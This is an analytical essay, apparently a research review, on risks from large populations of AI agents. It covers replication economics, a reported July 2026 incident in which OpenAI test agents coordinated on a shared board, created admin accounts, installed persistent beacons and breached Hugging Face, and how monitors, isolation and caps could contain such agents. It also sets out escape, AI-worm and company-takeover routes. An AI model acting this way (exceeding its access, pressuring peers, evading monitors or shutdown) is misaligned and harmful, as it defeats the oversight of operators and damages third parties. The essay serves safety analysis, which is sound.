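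Detection is likely to get easier as a population grows, since more agents make more login attempts and move more data. Even a small resulting rise in losses could cancel the benefit of growth. With β = 0.05, doubling the example population from 55 to 110 raises its average gain per attempt from 20% to about 26% of its size, so losing an extra six percentage points would offset the improvement. With β = 0.01, an extra loss of just over one point would be enough.

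A population may also lose many copies at once. A single patch can cut off every copy that relies on the same flaw, and defenders may learn from one captured copy how to find others. However, Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving copies could retake cleaned machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, argues that copies better at hiding or earning money would outcompete the rest, which would lower losses over time. This requires copies to differ in ways they pass on. Copies with identical weights could still differ in their notes, prompts and tools.

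The equation describes average growth, but a typical population does worse than the average. At the 10% break-even rate, a successful attempt leaves the example population at 2.8 times its previous size, and a failed one leaves it at 0.8 times. One success and nine failures, a typical run of ten attempts, would reduce it to 38% of its starting size. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations become enormous. A typical population needs a success rate of about 18% to hold its size, which raises the threshold from 55 agents to about 340. A population making many separate attempts at once would depend less on luck but would lose some of the benefit of working together.

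### Paying for the computers

The model simply counts an agent that cannot pay its bill as a loss. In practice, money might be the main limit on a population that rents its machines. METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, drawing on METR, includes earning money and adapting to security measures among the abilities such agents need beyond copying files.

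Earlier tests often did not require the agent to pay for its own computing. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a METR task in which the agent received an Amazon cloud account and only had to set up a server on it. Other evaluations test whether a model can create a Bitcoin wallet. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is practically the same as acquiring resources, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. That seems right, but creating a wallet does not put any money in it, so the wallet test is weak evidence of whether an agent could support itself.

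Air and colleagues report that renting one A100, the chip that ran their smaller models, costs $1–2 an hour, and that renting the two H100s for their largest model costs $5–8 an hour. At those prices, a thousand of the cheaper servers would cost $24,000–48,000 a day, and a thousand of the more expensive ones would cost $120,000–192,000. One server can run several instances at once, so the cost per agent could be considerably lower.

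*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a study of how agents might support themselves, cites an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Renting an A100 GPU for a week costs $168–336, so this agent might have earned barely enough to keep one small model running, with almost nothing left over for a copy. A thousand copies doing the same would also compete for the same readers. Fraud or theft could pay far better, but would give banks and police a reason to look for the agents.

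Stolen computing power costs the agents nothing. Criminals already steal it through cryptojacking, the secret use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. But the owner may notice a busy GPU and take the machine back. Paying customers attract less attention, and some companies rent out powerful servers without checking who the customer is. The agents therefore have to choose between renting, which requires an income, and stealing, which probably means losing machines more often.

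A population of agents could try to limit its losses by dividing into small cells that use different methods and have no contact, as some criminal networks do. Finding one cell would not expose the others. But in Crawley and Tanaka's model, isolated cells count as separate populations. If the threshold for growth is 55 agents, twenty cells of 50 would all shrink, while a connected group of 1,000 would grow. Communication between the cells would avoid this problem, but it would also give investigators something to follow.

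Recruiting agents that are already running avoids the problem of cost, since their owners pay for them. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses an infectious-disease model to estimate how an attack would spread between AI agents. It assumes that each infected agent reaches five others per cycle and that operators reset 5% of infected agents per cycle. Even with the most resistant AI model, which the attack infected 40% of the time, about 95% of agents would end up infected. By the same formula, operators would have to reset more than two thirds of infected agents every cycle to end the outbreak.

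Unlike Crawley and Tanaka's collaborating population, this infection has no critical size, because each attack works equally well however many agents are already infected. It can only take over existing agents, so their number limits its spread. The 95% is a projection that depends heavily on the assumption of five contacts per cycle. An agent that rarely exchanges messages with strangers would be much harder to reach.

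Agents inside an AI company might have the easiest start, because the company already has the computers and pays for them. METR found that agents could start small unauthorised deployments there, but according to its *Progress Report* (2026), they could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. They were noticeably weaker at stealth and at anticipating opponents than at engineering.

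The study dates from early 2026, and METR expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months, so the study's reassuring findings may already be out of date. It also concerns machines that a single company owns and can switch off. If the copies were spread over rented and stolen machines in several countries, many different owners would have to find and remove them. How quickly they would do so is as poorly measured as β.

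## Why are many brief instances harder to oversee than one agent?

Oversight can fail even when every agent runs on its developer's own computers. OpenAI ran all the agents in the July 2026 incident, kept their records and could have stopped them at any time. It still didn't suspect them until nine days after they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Ordinary carelessness is part of the explanation, but having many short-lived agents also made oversight harder in four ways. It made oversight easier in some other ways, and both effects matter for choosing remedies.

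### The plan is in pieces

When a single agent breaks into a system, its record covers the whole attack, including the reasons, the failed attempts and the result. In July, this information was spread over many records. Wijk and colleagues trace the search for Hugging Face logins to 9 July, when the agent that had founded the message board came across a restricted dataset and asked on the board about logins. Four other agents then found the logins, got into private files, organised the attack and ran the first commands.

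Someone who read only the founder's record of that morning would have seen an agent asking for a login. To connect the records, the investigators had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, and reconstruct the order of events because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. A monitor that judges each record separately has the same problem, but has to solve it during the attack.

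### Too much to read

The board held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, they would contain about a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than thirty years to read them.

METR (2026) estimates that having AI agents do most of this reading cost about $400,000 in computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript, for about one week of activity. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too long to check properly and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

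A single agent doing the same work would have written as much, but far more slowly. If each of the 1,200 agents on the board ran for one day, one agent would have needed more than three years, and people might have kept up with it.

### Stopping one instance

Stopping a lone agent usually ends its project, but in a group, other instances may still have the stopped agent's notes, tools and the access it obtained. OpenAI's technical report lists what its staff had to remove in the first hours of 20 July, including 22 administrator accounts agents had created and 311 software repositories they had used for messages. Agents had also installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds and could keep doing so after the agent that installed it had stopped.

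New instances can also find and use what earlier ones left behind. After 13 July, another set of agents found the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages.

Stopping every instance of a model requires knowing where they all are. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of models behind the attack, then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

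### What a small test can miss

Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would open an unauthorised channel to other agents. A test with 100 agents has about a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a run with 30,000 has a 95% chance. Once one agent has opened the channel, it no longer matters that few would do so, because the others only have to join. In July, nearly all the agents already on the board joined the attack.

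A small test can also mislead when no agent is unusual. In Crawley and Tanaka's growth model, 16 agents may die out even though 500 of the same agents would multiply. In the sepsis experiment, agents that made safe choices alone made worse ones in a team. The length of the test also matters, since OpenAI's agents were more likely to use the board when they had more room to reason.

### What makes groups easier to oversee

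Agents that work together usually have to communicate, and this leaves traces. The July agents began their messages with the same two letters, so a simple text search could find 1,196 relevant transcripts. Unlike a lone agent, they also had to explain their plans to agents that knew nothing about them, which gave investigators an account in more or less readable English. Their traffic also brought down the package store on 4 July, which is how OpenAI discovered that they had taken it over.

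But traces help only if someone looks at them and understands them. OpenAI's staff had seen the first board in May and again in June. Agents can also coordinate without messages, as Anthropic's sales agents did when they matched one another's prices by watching a public list.

A group is weaker when its instances run only briefly. Instances forget, run out of budget, and may know little about what happened before they started. When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, one of the remaining agents thought an overloaded server had caused the error and decided to wait for it to recover.

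An overseer can therefore benefit from brief instances if nothing they write reaches the next one. Brief instances become harder to oversee when they share a place to write, because the group then keeps its knowledge while the records of how it got that knowledge are scattered. This gives overseers a good reason to start by checking the shared places.

### Separate logins and real isolation

Many of OpenAI's agents shared one login. Giving each agent its own would limit what it can reach and make it easier to tell from a log which agent did what, but separate logins are not enough. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work on 5 and 6 July, and agents had a new board two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuilt store let an agent create folders without logging in.

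Instances are isolated only if none of them can write anything where an unrelated instance can read it. OpenAI has since removed the store from this research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that keep a program separate from the real computer. Two separate layers of network controls surround these machines, so a single flaw should not let agents escape.

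This is the most convincing remedy for agents that are supposed to work alone, because it doesn't depend on guessing their goals. It suits teams less well. The thousand agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem needed a shared code repository and database, and anything that all the agents in a team can write to can also carry messages their operator did not intend.

Isolation can also make a test less realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents internet access in a hacking test because real attackers have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI resumed most of its testing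 around the start of October.

Isolation software has flaws too, and the July agents were good at finding unknown ones. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies locked their systems down quickly after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. An operator who relies on isolation alone may not find out when it fails.

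### Watching the whole group

OpenAI's other main change is to have AI systems monitor what more of its agents write and do. It already monitored many agents this way, but not the ones in the July tests. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in a test. For its Astra models, the rule covers all tool use.

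OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators that use more computing power. These look at the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so monitoring 10,000 agents takes about as much as running another 2,000.

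OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had studied the incident and then improved its monitors' ability to spot the behaviour involved. An alert also doesn't help if people misjudge it, as OpenAI's staff did in June when they let the test continue. The new rule requires a pause in doubtful cases, which addresses that mistake and may matter more than the better detectors.

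Checking every flagged agent also takes a lot of staff time. If a monitor wrongly flags one agent in a thousand, a run of 30,000 agents produces 30 false alarms. Clearing them at half an hour each would take 15 hours, and people who deal with false alarms all day tend to start dismissing alarms.

A monitor has to compare instances as well as read each one to catch a plan that is split across them. Some signs are clearer in the totals than in any one record. On 11 July, hundreds of agents abandoned their other work to join the attack, and a simple tally of the outside services they were contacting would have shown a sharp change. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour its staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs.

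AI agents are also getting harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report of 2 December, that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. 冷眸 reports that in the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor with access only to its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model's safeguards were off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused.

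### Adding agents in steps

Crawley and Tanaka advise enlarging groups gradually. A developer that eventually wants 10,000 agents might first run 10, then 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000. At each size it could measure how often agents use channels they were not given, how much more the group can do than before, and how much of the group's activity the monitors catch. A sudden change in any of these would be a reason to stop.

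The six smaller runs use 4,440 agents in all, so if every run lasts equally long, they add a moderate cost, about 44% of the largest run's. They would probably reveal any problem that grows steadily with the number of agents, as well as any that appears only above a threshold, if that threshold lies within the range tested.

The smaller runs are much worse at revealing rare events. If one agent in 10,000 would open an unauthorised channel, the six smaller runs together have only about a 36% chance of including such an agent. A developer could work around this by opening the channel itself and seeing what the other agents do with it, much as researchers did after the July incident. That shows how a group would behave once the rare event has happened, but not how often it happens.

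The closest existing practice to testing agents in groups of increasing size is OpenAI's decision, announced in August, to hold off on its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trains and tests at a smaller scale. The company also paused such training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. But this approach increases the scale of training in steps, not the number of agents, so a model that passes could still go straight from a test with a few agents to a run with thousands. Developers would also have to repeat the tests at each group size for every new model, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to skip them.

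### Who is in charge?

Naming one agent as safety lead takes little effort, and it helped in the experiment with sepsis patients. It makes sense when an operator has put together a team. But in July, OpenAI believed it was running tens of thousands of separate tests, so it had no team to name a lead for.

A safety lead may also yield to pressure from other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach its models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It is also expanding the use of graders that reward a model for stopping, or asking for clarification, when a task is broken or impossible. This addresses one of the main causes of the July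 incident, but nobody yet knows how reliably models will follow this training when hundreds of other agents urge them not to.

Putting a particular person in charge is probably more important. The people at OpenAI who saw the early signs were not the leaders responsible for handling incidents. The company's new procedure is meant to specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI is also developing tools that let staff halt every run of a given type at once, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

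### A limit on numbers

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, makes a much blunter proposal, that governments outlaw large swarms. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks agents need a person involved to make sure they behave well, and that a person can do this for perhaps fewer than ten agents at a time. He cites a Google DeepMind paper that relies on agents to monitor each other, though the paper describes how they would do so as an unsolved problem.

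A cap on the number of agents has advantages. Counting agents is easier than judging their intentions, and a small group is less likely to contain an agent that starts harmful behavior. If groups have a critical size, a low enough cap would keep them below it.

But a limit of ten would rule out much useful work, including the code migrations and the Navier–Stokes proof, and would still leave too much for a person to review. At a million tokens each, ten transcripts would take one person about 500 hours to read. Criminals and agents that copy themselves without permission would ignore the limit.

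It is also unclear what the law would count. An ordinary programming job might break it if sub-agents counted, while a law covering only agents that someone had deliberately grouped would have permitted the July tests, in which each agent was officially working alone. A better version would limit how many agents can reach the same writable service, whether or not they are supposed to cooperate. This limit would have applied to the package store, and a company could adopt it without waiting for a law.

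### Outside investigators

METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents act against people's intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, it had already documented 44 such incidents in a May 2026 report, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

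The July investigation shows why it helps to have outsiders inside the company. They could ask for missing data, which changed their findings considerably. But OpenAI set the limits of what they could study, and outsiders who depend on a company's goodwill may lose access when they need it most.

This kind of investigation also happens after the incident. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while the July agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in hours. Investigators who worked at a company all year might notice early signs, such as the notes in May, but they could not replace continuous monitoring.

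### Laws and standards

Official bodies have so far moved mainly toward voluntary standards. In September 2026 the British prime minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable AI. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute will help developers agree on good practice, which might later feed into formal technical standards, but is not seeking to impose requirements. Voluntary standards can adapt quickly, which is useful when nobody knows the right way to test a thousand agents, but companies can decline to follow them.

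Authorities can also act after an incident without a special law on groups of agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation, and that other states asked the company to preserve documents.

The laws that single out powerful AI mostly use criteria based on the model. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither threshold depends on how many instances someone runs, so running ten thousand copies of a smaller model does not bring it over either one.

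## How much harm could such agents do?

The break-in of July 2026 hurt nobody and did little economic damage. People who think a more capable group of agents could do far worse describe three main ways it might happen. The agents could attack computers on a huge scale, manipulate public opinion, or secretly take over an AI company. Some of the steps need only a narrow skill, but others seem to need broad competence, which the argument is not supposed to depend on.

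### Amodei's warning about the internet

The best-known warning about a large cyberattack comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a swarm as misaligned as the July agents but more capable could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of his writing, or between about March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that AI keeps improving at an accelerating rate, and he wrote the essay to argue for slowing it down.

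In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel thinks persistent swarms could do many billions of dollars of damage today, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Both may be right, because a group of agents could do enormous harm while controlling a tiny part of the internet. The NotPetya cyberattack, for example, started from one Ukrainian accounting program.

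Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raises a more practical difficulty. An ordinary botnet costs very little to run once it has hijacked its devices, but an AI swarm needs a model and a lot of computing power. The provider of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use an open-weight model have to pay for the computing. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

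That constraint is already weakening. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to run its model on the machines it infects, and Zhou and Freeman ran one copy of a model across 15 cheap TV boxes. They used Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of such boxes, to estimate how an AI worm might spread. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026), Kimwolf had more than two million devices at its peak. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 130,000 copies of the model. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the copies would produce as many tokens in a month as OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes.

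If each copy took 71 to 150 hours to set up another, and nobody removed any, one copy would grow to 130,000 in about 7 to 15 weeks. This is a very rough calculation. It assumes that every box stays online, and because the model is much weaker than OpenAI's, the same number of tokens would achieve far less. Zhou and Freeman call their estimate rough too, since it rests on one type of gadget and one past botnet. Still, a shortage of computing power seems likely to limit how clever an AI worm can be more than how large it can grow.

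### One scarce skill

Worms caused what may be the most expensive cyberattacks in history. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, think such attacks are rare because attackers lack the skill to write what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit must work against widely used software, spread without the victim clicking on anything, and let the attacker run commands with high privileges. Halstead and Righetti and the people they surveyed broadly agree that writing one is much harder than the rest of the work, in many cases by a factor of ten or more.

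Two computer worms from 2017 give some idea of how much harm self-copying software can do. In April of that year, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked advanced exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in the worms WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think modest changes to the code could have raised the damage to around $100 billion. An accidental off switch halted WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine.

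This strongly supports premise 1, that a narrow skill is enough for some harmful acts, because a large number of attackers seem to lack mainly one skill needed to cause damage in the billions. Many of them would be willing to cause such damage. Between 1998 and 2005, when breaking into computers was easier, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of systems.

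Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The typical respondent thought this would roughly triple the chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026. In their forecasts, expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so these are little more than order-of-magnitude estimates. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic's Mythos model proved much better than earlier models at writing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative.

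One existing example comes close. Sabin reports that researchers at the security firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything.

The survey concerns people who use AI to write an ordinary worm. A large group of agents could search for the exploit, a task well suited to many instances, and then shut down. The worm would carry no model, so it could spread as fast as WannaCry did. This is probably the easiest way for agents to contribute to damage on the scale of $100 billion, and they wouldn't have to copy themselves, survive for months or disobey anyone.

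An AI-driven worm would be slower but harder to stop with a single patch. Guan and colleagues built one that read public security notices and exploited three flaws disclosed after its model's training ended. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can hide. It also notes that ordinary measures, such as dividing up a network, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines, still block the worm's spread.

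| Step in a cyberattack | What it seems to need | What people have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a powerful flaw in widely used software | Narrow skill | AI helped build the WeChat worm |
| Spread to many machines | Narrow skill, or an ordinary worm | WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of systems; an AI-driven worm reached about 20 of 33 in a laboratory |
| Do the damage | Hardly any skill | About $10 billion from NotPetya |
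| Keep the machines while people try to clear them | Broad competence, unless the owners don't notice | No known case involving AI-driven worms |

### Swarms that people aim at voters

A person can also give a group of agents a harmful aim. The argument then doesn't need premise 4, that the group's aim departs from its operators' wishes. Sabin reports that Google and Anthropic described several cases in September in which criminals and state-backed hackers used swarms to automate cyberattacks. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* quotes the OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton, who expects attackers to deliberately deploy groups like the one that formed in July.

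Propaganda may suit such groups even better. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, which the journal *Science* published in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and 21 co-authors, including Bostrom and Baronchelli, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories;
- work toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
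- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond;
- need very little human oversight;
- can operate on several platforms.

Short-lived instances can meet the condition about identity because an account's name, history and opinions fit in a file. One instance can write today's post and another can write tomorrow's, and readers will think the same person wrote both.

Older botnets posted much the same text from many accounts, so platforms could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too similarly. A swarm can instead give each account its own slang, interests and posting times. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay on the paper, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst compare a swarm to a coordinated social organism and earlier botnets to a megaphone.

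The main danger they describe is a fake consensus, since people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Suppose 200 residents discuss a planned housing development online and 80 of them support it. If someone adds 100 fake residents who all support it, apparent support rises from 40% to 60%. The fake residents can have this effect without good arguments, as long as they seem real and independent of one another.

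Schroeder and colleagues have good evidence for some parts of their argument. In laboratory studies, language models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs. Deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that hardly anyone visits, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data.

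None of these cases meets the definition of a swarm, and none measures how a swarm changed a vote. A volunteer reading a model's arguments in a laboratory also pays much closer attention than someone scrolling past hundreds of posts. In the paper's best real-world measurement, however, which covers Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers could not detect any effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human staff, which AI would remove. That may be right, but the result is also evidence that producing a lot of propaganda is much easier than influencing people with it. They acknowledge the uncertainty and say the harms may occur under certain conditions.

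Running the accounts takes fluent writing and some knowledge of each community, which today's models have. Changing many people's minds takes persuasion that works outside the laboratory, which remains unproven. Causing a national disaster would take much more than changed minds. In the most extreme case Schroeder and colleagues describe, a swarm spreads doubt about courts and election officials until the public accepts "emergency" measures such as a postponed election. But a politician would still have to postpone the election, and officials and police would have to go along. These people would supply the broad competence needed at that stage, so the agents wouldn't need to have it themselves.

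The paper mainly proposes that platforms constantly look for suspicious coordination between accounts and let outsiders audit the results, which avoids having to decide which posts are true. But swarms can learn to imitate real grassroots movements, and platforms may not try very hard, because fake accounts increase the activity that brings in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest removing noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores. Even catching a swarm doesn't completely defeat it, since some operators would welcome the publicity, because people who know that many accounts are fake start to doubt the real ones.

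### Taking over an AI company from inside

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July incident, describes one way humans could lose control altogether. It begins with a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on an AI company's own computers without the company's knowledge.

| Step in Cotra's route | What it seems to need | What people have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a hidden group inside the company | Narrow skill in hacking and engineering | Agents gained administrator access at OpenAI in July 2026 |
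| Weaken the systems meant to find it | Narrow skill, and a good idea of how people investigate | Agents falsified their own records in small trials |
| Bring newer, more capable models into the group | Influence over their training, or persuasion | A different model reused stolen keys that earlier agents had left behind |
| Control the company's work and its future models | Broad competence, which the newer models would supply | Nothing |
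| Seize hard power once governments and armies depend on AI | Broad competence, and people who have handed over control | Nothing |

At the end of August 2026, Cotra thought leading agents would probably be able to set up such a deployment within six months. This forecast covers only the start of the route to an AI takeover, though some readers took it to mean that AI would take over in that time.

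Such agents could plausibly start an attack. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts that some of the July agents turned to OpenAI's own systems after attacking Hugging Face. But those agents weren't trying to stay hidden for long, and METR's study from earlier in the year found that agents could not keep a deployment running against a determined investigation.

A group of agents would find it hard to bring in newer models. A new model has different weights, so it wouldn't automatically share the group's aim, and it might report the group. The group would have to persuade it or interfere with its training, for example by changing the training data or the program that scores its answers. Something like this happened by accident before the July incident, when OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. To do it on purpose, a group would need to know which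 changes would produce the loyalty it wanted, a problem that AI companies themselves have not solved.

The company would also have to let AI do most of its work. Amodei says that AI progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to help build the next generation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, have found a limit to this so far. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote about their own open-ended AI research. Companies can delegate a great deal of work and still decide what to work on, but Cotra's route requires them to delegate that decision too.

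The route can also fail at any of its five steps. If each step had a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole route would have about a 3% chance, which would still be far too high for an outcome this bad.

Cotra's route is therefore a poor example of catastrophe without general intelligence. The original agents only have to stay hidden and influence their successors. Those successors are more capable, and by the time they run a company and threaten governments, they would count as AGI by most definitions. The route does support the claim that the danger from AGI could begin with agents below that level, because they might determine whose aims the first AGI serves. If that is right, companies should protect their training systems from the agents they have now, before their models are close to AGI.

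### From serious harm to catastrophe

Even a loss of $100 billion would be only about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Spread over many countries, it would be very serious, but not a catastrophe in the sense of mass deaths or a long collapse of power and payment systems. The length of time essential services are down matters more than the financial loss, and WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service for about a week. To cause a collapse, a group of agents would probably have to keep adapting for months while people tried to stop them, do lasting physical damage, or gain control of institutions.

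Agents can adapt within one skill, as Guan and colleagues showed with a worm that exploited flaws its model had never encountered in training. But a government in a national emergency would do more than patch software. It could order internet providers to disconnect infected customers, tell banks to freeze accounts, seize servers, and send engineers to restart equipment by hand. Each measure would pose a different kind of problem for the agents, and the next might be one nobody had tried before. A group of agents that could overcome such measures for months would be hard to tell apart from a generally intelligent one.

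Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A long struggle against a whole society would be extremely open-ended. The agents could not rehearse it, and they might learn that a plan was bad only after losing most of their machines.

The agents might not have to adapt if nobody is looking for them. The owner of a cheap TV box may never notice that it is infected, so a botnet could last for months. Doing great harm would prompt people to hunt for it, but the agents could spread quietly, do nothing harmful for a long time, and then attack once. They would have to keep a shared aim across thousands of short-lived instances, but they would need a much narrower range of abilities than they would to fight back against defenders.

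Software can do physical harm without robots, for instance by cutting off electricity or disabling hospital equipment. Making the damage last is harder. People can usually restore a computer from a backup, so a long blackout would probably require destroying machinery that takes months to replace. To do that, the agents would have to learn in detail how each plant works. They could also hire people to do physical work, but they would have to keep deceiving those people until the job was done.

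Institutions consist mostly of people, so an agent cannot command an army unless soldiers obey it or the army has put its systems under AI control. An agent would need extraordinary political skill to win over the soldiers, but it would only need to be good at hacking to take over a system that already controls the weapons. The range of abilities an agent needs therefore depends partly on how much control people hand over to AI.

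A group of agents could hardly do all of this alone without general intelligence. Catastrophe without AGI is still possible if a single fast attack does enough damage before anyone can respond, or if people supply the competence that the agents lack. A hostile state, for example, could choose the targets, pay for the computers, and respond to the defenders' actions. A single attack would have to be unusually destructive. Catastrophe with human help seems more likely to me than agents causing one alone, but it is a danger of misuse rather than of agents escaping control.

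### Resilience and the speed of human change

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so neither alignment nor keeping models out of the wrong hands can be the only defence. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence and want to make it central.

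Their view about the pace of change is a good objection to the later part of Cotra's route. A hidden group cannot seize power through governments and armies until those institutions depend on AI, which takes years of buying, testing and changing the rules. Each delay gives people another chance to discover the group.

Slow adoption is a much weaker reply to the danger of a cyberattack. An attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything new, because their computers are already connected. Slow change helps the attacker, as it did when NotPetya spread through flaws that already had patches. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm that exploits new flaws within days of their announcement could outpace most organisations. When Halstead and Righetti asked about giving trusted defenders a powerful model four months before everyone else, several respondents doubted that this would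 be enough time.

The case for resilience holds even if change is fast. Suppose an attack shuts down 1,000 companies, each of which loses $1 million a day. If they need 20 days to recover, they lose $20 billion. With good backups and practice at restoring them, they might recover in two days and lose $2 billion, a saving of $18 billion. Better security that kept out half of the attacks would save only $10 billion. Backups also work equally well whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or a group of agents, so nobody has to settle what counts as AGI before paying for them. They do far less against a swarm that spreads propaganda or a hidden group inside an AI company, because in those cases there is no obvious moment to start recovering.

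Resilience may not stay neglected for long. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. But that money can protect a hospital only after someone has spent it on better systems and trained the staff to use them.

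Amodei would rather slow AI down so that safety work can catch up, and thinks that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to treating it as the main way to keep society safe. The two approaches are more compatible than their supporters tend to suggest, since hospitals and power companies need time to prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

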